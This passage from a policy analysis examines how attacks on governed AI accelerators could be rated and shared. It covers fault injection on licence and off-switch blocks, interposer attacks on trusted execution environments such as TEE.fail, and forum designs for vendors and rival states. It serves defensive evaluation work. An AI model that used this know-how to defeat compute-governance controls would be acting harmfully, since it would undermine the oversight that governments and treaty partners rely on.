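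The guide adds few points for this risk. The extra points it gives for a difficult package are meant to cover all the work of preparing it. A package whose removal is quite likely to destroy the chip normally counts as medium difficulty, worth three points in total. That is reasonable when a destroyed sample costs a few euros, but with accelerators, destroyed samples could be the attacker's largest expense.

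If one small block checks the licence, an attacker may only need to find and disable that block, however large the chip is. But a large chip also has room for the thousands of security blocks in the off-switch proposal. Evaluators would then have to work out how many blocks an attacker must disable to get useful performance, and whether a single fault, such as a brief change in voltage, could affect them all at once. The proposal would store some settings in antifuse memory, which the manufacturer writes permanently in a trusted facility, so that an attacker cannot later corrupt the writing process by interfering with the voltage.

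Vendors might also sell almost the same chip with the governance functions turned off, perhaps in the United States, since the Huizenga text exempts chips there. Under the JHAS rules, this version would be a sibling product, and evaluators would have to assume that a state could get one.

Another difference, which O'Donoghue points out, is that vendors regularly patch connected devices but not most smartcards. A firmware flaw in an AI chip need not last as long as the hardware, and an attack that takes six months to develop may be useless if the vendor changes the firmware every three months.

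But unlike a bank, which wants its cards to be secure, the owner of a governed chip may not want the update, because the flaw could help it evade a limit. The vendor could require current firmware for each new licence and block the chip from reinstalling older versions, though no update can repair a circuit that an attacker has cut. Evaluators would need to test both protections as well as the flaw itself, and estimate how long a disconnected chip could keep running on its last licence.

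### Attacks on trusted hardware in data centres

An attacker might not have to open the accelerator. Many server processors offer a trusted execution environment, which encrypts a customer's data in memory and signs a statement about the running software. It is meant to protect the data even from the company that operates the server. Some governance proposals would use the equivalent technology on AI chips to isolate the functions that enforce the rules.

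In autumn 2025 academic researchers published three physical attacks on this technology: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. All three placed a small circuit board between a server's processor and its memory that could record or redirect encrypted data. The parts cost about $50 for Battering RAM and up to about $1,000 for the others. The encryption always turned the same data at the same address into the same scrambled value, so WireTap and TEE.fail could recognise repeated values and work out signing keys. TEE.fail could then present an unprotected machine as a protected one, which also undermined Nvidia's protection for AI computing because it relied on the processor's signed statement.

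An attack of this type might take an expert over a month to develop with standard equipment, and a proficient attacker less than a day to repeat. Under the JHAS table, it would score 11 points for identification and 7 for exploitation. The total of 18 is far below what a bank card needs, although the makers of the attacked products had never claimed to meet that standard.

Intel and AMD responded that their products were not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind. That is defensible for ordinary cloud computing, where the operator has locked doors, guards and a reputation to protect. It is harder to defend for a governed AI chip, because the chip's owner may be the attacker and also employ the guards. Accelerators are somewhat better protected because their main memory is inside the package, where fitting an extra board would be much harder, but their connections to the server's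 processor and to other accelerators are still outside it.

A vendor could leave the data centre's owner out of the threats in its security target and still obtain a Common Criteria certificate. A government that wanted the certificate to cover governance functions would have to specify the owner as an attacker with unlimited physical access and the resources of a state. It would also have to include the server in the evaluation, because even a perfectly secure accelerator could accept a false statement from the processor beside it.

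## Who could belong to a forum for governed AI chips, and who would trust it

Nobody appears to have published a plan for an AI-chip version of JHAS. Aarne and Petrie (2025) come closest in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They expect that states relying on governed chips would eventually need an "international body or forum" to agree on a trusted design, oversee the factories and keep a register of chips and data centres. They would also let researchers attack sample devices, but they do not propose a restricted catalogue of the results.

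Other proposals would create closed groups for related subjects. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) suggests an information sharing and analysis centre for AI companies, covering incidents such as break-ins and stolen models. Mike Lyden of Draper Laboratory, an American research organisation, called for a centre for the microelectronics industry at a workshop described in the National Academies' *Enabling a Resilient U.S. Microelectronics Ecosystem* (2024). In August 2026 a group of more than 120 technology organisations published plans for a confidential exchange on threats from AI agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*.

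With no detailed plan to examine, the arguments for and against an AI-chip forum have to start from the experience with smartcards.

### Why the industry might pool its attacks

Only a few companies design the most powerful AI accelerators. They share many suppliers, and some share security components. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded Caliptra, an open-source root of trust, according to *OCP S.A.F.E. Assessments*, a page by IOActive, which reviews data-centre hardware. A root of trust is the small circuit that proves a chip's identity and checks its firmware. If a laboratory found a fault attack on Caliptra, every company that had built it into a chip would need to know.

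Testing is also expensive. If a laboratory destroyed 50 accelerators while learning to reach the circuits through the back of the silicon, it would spend $1.75 million on chips alone, at $35,000 each. Five laboratories learning this separately would spend $8.75 million before any of them had tested a governance function. The figure of 50 is a guess, but sharing such basic skills would save much more money than it does for smartcards.

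*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which sets requirements for protecting AI systems against the most capable states, warns that hardware security features take years to develop and that customers cannot gain influence over a vendor's plans retroactively. It adds that the threat models for commercial accelerators exclude physical attacks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms and another four years to get them into enough data centres. If evaluators found a basic weakness only after a treaty or export rule depended on the chips, fixing it might take just as long.

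JHAS gives vendors this kind of early warning, but EUCLEAK showed that laboratories can know a general method and still miss a weakness in a particular product.

An AI-chip forum would also have trouble attracting members at first. Smartcard vendors take part in JHAS because they need certificates. No comparable requirement applies to AI accelerators, so a vendor would have little reason to tell competitors about weaknesses in its chips.

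Large customers could change that. The Open Compute Project, an association of data-centre operators and their suppliers, runs a security review programme called S.A.F.E. IOActive reports that since October 2025 Microsoft has required companies to get a S.A.F.E. review at least once a year if they want Microsoft to sign certain start-up software. A handful of cloud companies buy a large share of the world's accelerators, and they could demand physical testing in the same way.

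### The adversary as a member

A forum for governed chips would have to keep the attack methods it shares from states, which can get into a closed group in ways that ordinary criminals can't. A state could recruit a member, place one, or invest in a company that has a seat. Gekker and colleagues cite a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets, including custom hardware designs, for China's benefit. They also describe North Korean operatives who used stolen identities to get American IT jobs. At the National Academies workshop, Lyden warned of "adversarial partnership", an attack made through venture capital funding.

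The risk grows with the number of people who have access. If each of $n$ people has the same independent chance $r$ of passing the catalogue to a hostile state in a given year, the chance of at least one leak in $T$ years is

$$1-(1-r)^{nT}$$

With $r$ at 0.5%, the chance of a leak within five years is 78% for a group of 60 and 31% for a group of 15. Nobody knows the real value of $r$, which would vary greatly from person to person, but a forum that admits everyone with relevant expertise would find it very hard to keep a secret from a determined state.

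Gekker and colleagues recommend background checks, repeated vetting and limiting access to what each person needs to know. In a chip forum, most members could receive the general method and the countermeasure, while only the laboratory, the affected vendor and the responsible authority received the exact settings. But Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that overly restrictive personnel rules can slow research and put off talented people, and hardware attackers are already scarce. Laboratories that see less detail will also find it harder to reach matching scores.

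A leak would show the hostile state how to carry out some attacks. It would also show which of the state's own methods were missing from the catalogue, and therefore which ones evaluators had probably not tested.

The forum could prepare for this by scoring each attack as if the hostile state already had the catalogue. In JHAS terms, every attack would count as mature from the day a laboratory reported it. More chips would fail, and vendors would complain, with some justification, that they were losing points for attacks hardly anyone could perform. But the rating would no longer depend on every member keeping the catalogue secret, which is probably worth the extra failures when the assumed attacker is a state.

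### One dominant vendor

Several large chip makers compete in the smartcard market, so a laboratory can describe an attack to JHAS without everyone knowing whose product it broke. But Nvidia sells most of the AI accelerators on the open market. In a forum for AI chips, other members would usually guess that an attack concerned Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia would give its competitors far more information than it received. Nvidia could also seriously damage the forum by leaving, and laboratories that depended on its fees would be reluctant to upset it.

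Nvidia does support confidential sharing in another field. Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* lists the company among the contributors to the exchange on AI agents, which would collect reports of incidents and near misses. However, reporting that an agent misbehaved is much less damaging to a company than explaining how to remove a licence check from its main product.

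The large cloud companies could provide some counterweight to Nvidia. Google and Amazon design their own accelerators and also rent out Nvidia's, so they have the expertise and a reason to question its claims. Customers already have a leading role in the S.A.F.E. programme, whose project leads come from Google and Microsoft, according to the Open Compute Project. But these customers also compete with Nvidia, and some would want lenient treatment for their own chips.

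A better safeguard would be to take the choice of laboratory away from the vendor. Vendors could pay into a common fund, and a public authority could assign the evaluations and change the laboratory regularly. Gekker and colleagues recommend rotating assessors, keeping audits separate from advisory work and giving governments the power to make spot checks. If an export licence depended on the evaluation, Nvidia could not avoid it by leaving the forum. The arrangement would still depend on a government willing to delay sales by one of its most valuable companies.

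### Tests the governed country cannot see

If American laboratories tested a location check in secret and announced that it only confirms where a chip is, a foreign government whose data centres use the chip could not verify this. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They add that such weaknesses might be even harder to spot in physical defences, whose design is a much less established science.

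A JHAS score indicates how hard it is for a chip's owner to defeat the chip's protections. The foreign government also wants to know whether somebody else can use the chip against its owner, for example by switching it off during a crisis. It could not learn this from the score, even if it accepted every number, because a chip could score 41 points and still contain a remote kill switch.

Opening the design to inspection would help, as would letting the foreign government choose chips at random and test them in its own laboratories. But neither these steps nor a more thorough evaluation would satisfy a government that objects to the rule itself, because a chip that resists tampering enforces that rule more effectively.

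### Existing models for a forum

Several existing arrangements could serve as models. They differ most in who sees the attack methods and who has the power to act on them.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | What they write down | Who decides | What outsiders see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JHAS | Certification bodies, laboratories, developers and end users | A restricted catalogue and a public rating guide | Certification bodies | The guide and the certificates |
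| GlobalPlatform's attack-expert group | Up to two experts from any GlobalPlatform member | Attack catalogues, ratings and guidance | Each assessor applies the guidance independently | Whatever GlobalPlatform publishes |
| Open Compute Project's S.A.F.E. | A vendor and an approved reviewer of its choice | A private technical report and a short public one | The vendor decides whether to publish | The short report, if the vendor releases it |
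| Classified government evaluation | Cleared officials and contractors | A classified report | The government | Perhaps a verdict |
| Public bounties | Anyone who can obtain a device | Reports to the sponsor | The sponsor decides what earns a reward | Often the details, after a fix |
| Joint inspection by rival states | Engineers and inspectors from each side | An agreed design and inspection records | Each state, or a joint body | Possibly the whole design |

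GlobalPlatform has the clearest entry rules. According to O'Donoghue, any member can join the group, whatever its country or class of membership, but may send only two people. They must have suitable expertise, sign a non-disclosure agreement and supply a public key, presumably so that others can send them encrypted files. The group also invites national bodies and other certification schemes.

The encryption rule protects a file from interception but doesn't stop a recipient from passing it on. The limit of two people keeps the group small and prevents a large vendor from sending most of the attendees, though a state could still influence several member companies. Admitting experts from any country makes sense for a standards body but would be hard to defend in a forum whose main adversary was a particular government.

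S.A.F.E. is the closest in subject to AI accelerators because it covers processors, graphics chips and other data-centre hardware. IOActive, which was one of its three founding reviewers and earns money from the reviews, describes three levels of review. Scope 1 covers source code and architecture, Scope 2 adds the barriers that isolate critical components, and Scope 3 adds physical attacks on parts such as roots of trust. Scope 3 findings are scored using the Joint Interpretation Library's method, so the smartcard scale is already used for data-centre hardware. IOActive's list of Scope 3 requirements covers fault injection and side channels but doesn't mention ion beams or probing.

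According to the Open Compute Project's *OCP S.A.F.E. Program*, a vendor joins the project and picks a reviewer from an approved list. The project encourages vendors to bring in the reviewer early in a chip's design, which is a good way to catch mistakes before the chip is manufactured. Vendors do not have to publish the results of this early work. Microsoft says that the short reports give the whole community access to the review results, but the vendor can delay publication or decide against it. The security consultancy NCC Group describes the outcome as "only an assurance that a review was performed with a common, standardized approach".

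S.A.F.E. therefore offers common testing but no shared pool of attacks. A reviewer's findings about one chip stay in a private report, although the vendor may share unpublished findings with cloud customers under a non-disclosure agreement. A forum could build on that practice by asking vendors to share the general attack method with other reviewers too.

Governments can draw on intelligence that commercial reviewers lack. Gekker and colleagues write that government teams with this intelligence can give better assessments than commercial ones because they know more about what hostile states do. Employees of Irregular, which sells such assessments commercially, helped write this, so the claim at least goes against their business interest. A classified evaluation could also use methods that an agency would never show to a vendor. But the agency might find a weakness and keep it secret for its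 own operations, and allies would have to take the verdict on trust.

Public bounties work best for code and for designs that anyone can read. *Raising Awareness of Hardware Security Weaknesses* (Kanuparthi and Khattri, 2025) describes Intel's support for a competition to find flaws in realistic open-source chip designs. Invasive attacks on finished accelerators cost far more. Destroying 20 chips would cost $700,000, so a $100,000 prize would attract nobody unless the sponsor supplied the hardware. A hostile state could also outbid almost any sponsor for a working attack. Longview Philanthropy, a grant-maker, has offered $2 million to $10 million for work on mechanisms of this kind, including attempts to break them. That is a useful start, but it would pay for little research if much of it were spent on sample chips.

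A small JHAS-like group with a cleared inner circle, combined with bug bounties for the firmware, looks like the most practical of these arrangements for chips used to implement one country's rules. It would not resolve the foreign government's doubts, which matter much more if that government has to agree to the system.

### Export control and competition law

Export law may determine who can join the forum before members consider whom to trust. The US Export Administration Regulations cover technical information as well as goods, and disclosing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country. Disclosing it on a conference call with a laboratory abroad can also be an export. A general method for thinning silicon may be uncontrolled, while an explanation that includes the layout of a restricted accelerator might need a licence.

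The regulations generally do not apply to information that anyone can freely obtain. Members of a closed forum might therefore need a licence to discuss an attack in confidence, even though they could have published it without one.

Samples raise a similar problem, because an American vendor that sends advanced accelerators to a foreign laboratory is exporting them, even if the laboratory intends to destroy them in testing. The authorities could issue licences for named people and laboratories, or let national groups do the sensitive work and exchange only scores. Either would slow the forum's work. The easiest course would be to admit only countries that need few licences, but that would limit membership to allies.

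Competition law creates a different risk, because competing vendors would meet to discuss future products. In 2014 the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust problems. Sharing an attack method could fit that description. Vendors would find it much harder to justify agreeing on a late maturity date for the attack so that none of them had to redesign a chip.

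In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they had used technical meetings with Daimler to avoid competing on how well diesel cars cleaned their exhaust. Chip vendors could face similar penalties if they quietly agreed on how much protection was enough, or if they kept a new competitor out of the forum and then failed its chip with an attack from the restricted catalogue.

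A public authority could remove much of this risk by setting the dates and admitting members under published criteria. Gekker and colleagues name liability and contracts as barriers alongside antitrust, and suggest participation rules or safe harbours that protect companies sharing in good faith. They also want a clear boundary between security work and commercial coordination. For chips, members could discuss how an attack works but not prices, customers or launch dates. Existing non-disclosure agreements may be the most immediate obstacle, since a laboratory usually cannot describe a client's chip without the client's permission.

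### If the forum serves one country's export rules

A forum that supports American export controls can exclude the governed state. Its members would be vendors, cleared laboratories, large cloud companies and agencies from the United States and perhaps its allies. Secrecy would serve roughly the same purpose as in JHAS, because the likely attacker has no right to see the catalogue of attacks. Aarne and Petrie note that mechanisms for one country's export controls need not be internationally trustworthy, though they think transparency about what the mechanisms do would still be valuable.

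Customers in third countries are one reason for that transparency. A cloud company in the Gulf or South-East Asia may not intend to smuggle chips but may worry that the US government could switch off the ones it buys. The forum could let such customers, or laboratories acting for them, inspect the functions that affect the owner without showing them the attacks on those functions.

Allies could go further and set the rules together. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement among the states that produce the latest AI chips. These states could require features such as location checks and limits on links between chips because they control production. A common forum would then have the kind of power that JHAS gets from certificates. That power may not last, since *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the period when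 so few countries can make advanced chips is ending.

European laboratories may be uneasy about this role. Eurosmart argued, in response to the EU's proposed supply-chain rules, that technical certification should be kept separate from geopolitical judgements about suppliers. The forum could respect that distinction by reporting how much effort an attack takes and leaving export decisions to governments. In practice the two would be hard to separate, because everyone involved would know that a low score might block billions of dollars in sales.

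### If the forum serves an agreement between rivals

The state that might attack the chips would be a member of this forum, so the other members could no longer keep attack methods from it. Aarne and Petrie similarly argue that the main attackers of the system for overseeing production would be the participating states, which would know how it worked anyway, so publishing it would mostly help independent reviewers. This reasoning also applies to general attack methods, but less well to working scripts, which smugglers and other outsiders could also use.

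States would also have a reason to hold back their best attacks. Suppose a secret attack is worth $V$ to the state that has it. The rival has the same attack with probability $q$, and would cause harm $H$ by using it. Reporting the attack so that engineers can repair the weakness makes sense only if

$$qH > V$$

With $H$ at 100 and $V$ at 40, the state should report the attack only if it thinks its rival is more than 40% likely to have it. The state would be least likely to share its rarest and most valuable methods with the forum. A JHAS laboratory, by contrast, does not normally plan to use the attack.

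Rivals would therefore need protection that does not depend on their being candid with each other. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) says rival states need mechanisms that neither side can evade, and suggests routine audits against standards inspired by FIPS, the American standards for encryption hardware. Gekker and colleagues point out that the current standard, FIPS 140-3, was not explicitly designed to withstand state attackers, so the audits would have to go well beyond it.

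Aarne and Petrie describe three ways to get hardware that both sides trust. The states could review an existing design, create a new one together and justify each choice, or build the device so that neither has to trust the other's parts. In one version of the third approach, each bloc makes its own security processor, everything passes through both, and the device locks if their outputs differ. Countries outside the blocs could also trust it, as long as the blocs did not collude.

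This arrangement makes it difficult for one side to cheat alone, but either bloc could shut down the other's chips by hiding a command in its own processor that made the outputs differ. The circuit that compares the outputs also needs an enclosure that both sides trust. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting several enclosures made by different blocs. They also consider having each bloc build the enclosures for its rival's chips, as each would then want to make an enclosure that the other could not open.

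Inspectors would still have to check that factories built the agreed design. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists cameras, interviews with employees and human inspectors in the factories, along with records of each transfer of chips and components. Aarne and Petrie would have a representative of each major bloc on site at all times and would test a random sample of finished devices. If a cheat slips $n$ altered chips into production and inspectors sample a share $p$, the chance that they pick at least one is

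$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If 1,000 chips have been altered, testing one chip in 1,000 gives a 63% chance of picking at least one of them. If only 100 have been altered, the chance falls to about 10%, and raising it to 63% requires testing one chip in 100. In a production run of a million, that means testing 10,000 chips, worth $350 million at $35,000 each. Many of the tests would leave the chips usable, and Aarne and Petrie would reserve detailed imaging for a smaller sample. The calculation assumes that inspectors recognise any altered chip they test.

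This kind of sampling is much better at detecting large-scale cheating than at detecting a single altered chip. A few bad chips could be tolerable under an agreement that limits total computing power, but not under one that relies on a chip to guard a rival's confidential model.

A joint body could still borrow from JHAS by having each state keep its own restricted catalogue and report results on an agreed scale. A state could also prove that it had broken a chip without revealing its technique. The joint body would store a random number in a protected part of the chip, and the state's laboratory would extract the number and report it back. The test would not establish what resources the attack required, and a state planning to cheat would decline to take part. But a state that wanted a weakness repaired could use the test to show that the weakness was real.

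The states would also have to agree on what happens when one of them stops trusting the chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, combines on-chip mechanisms with tamper-proof cameras and visiting inspectors. If these did not provide enough assurance, owners would have to switch the hardware off, and inspectors would check that it stayed off. A successful attack could idle a country's data centres until engineers found a fix, so every state would be very careful about who had the authority to declare a chip broken.
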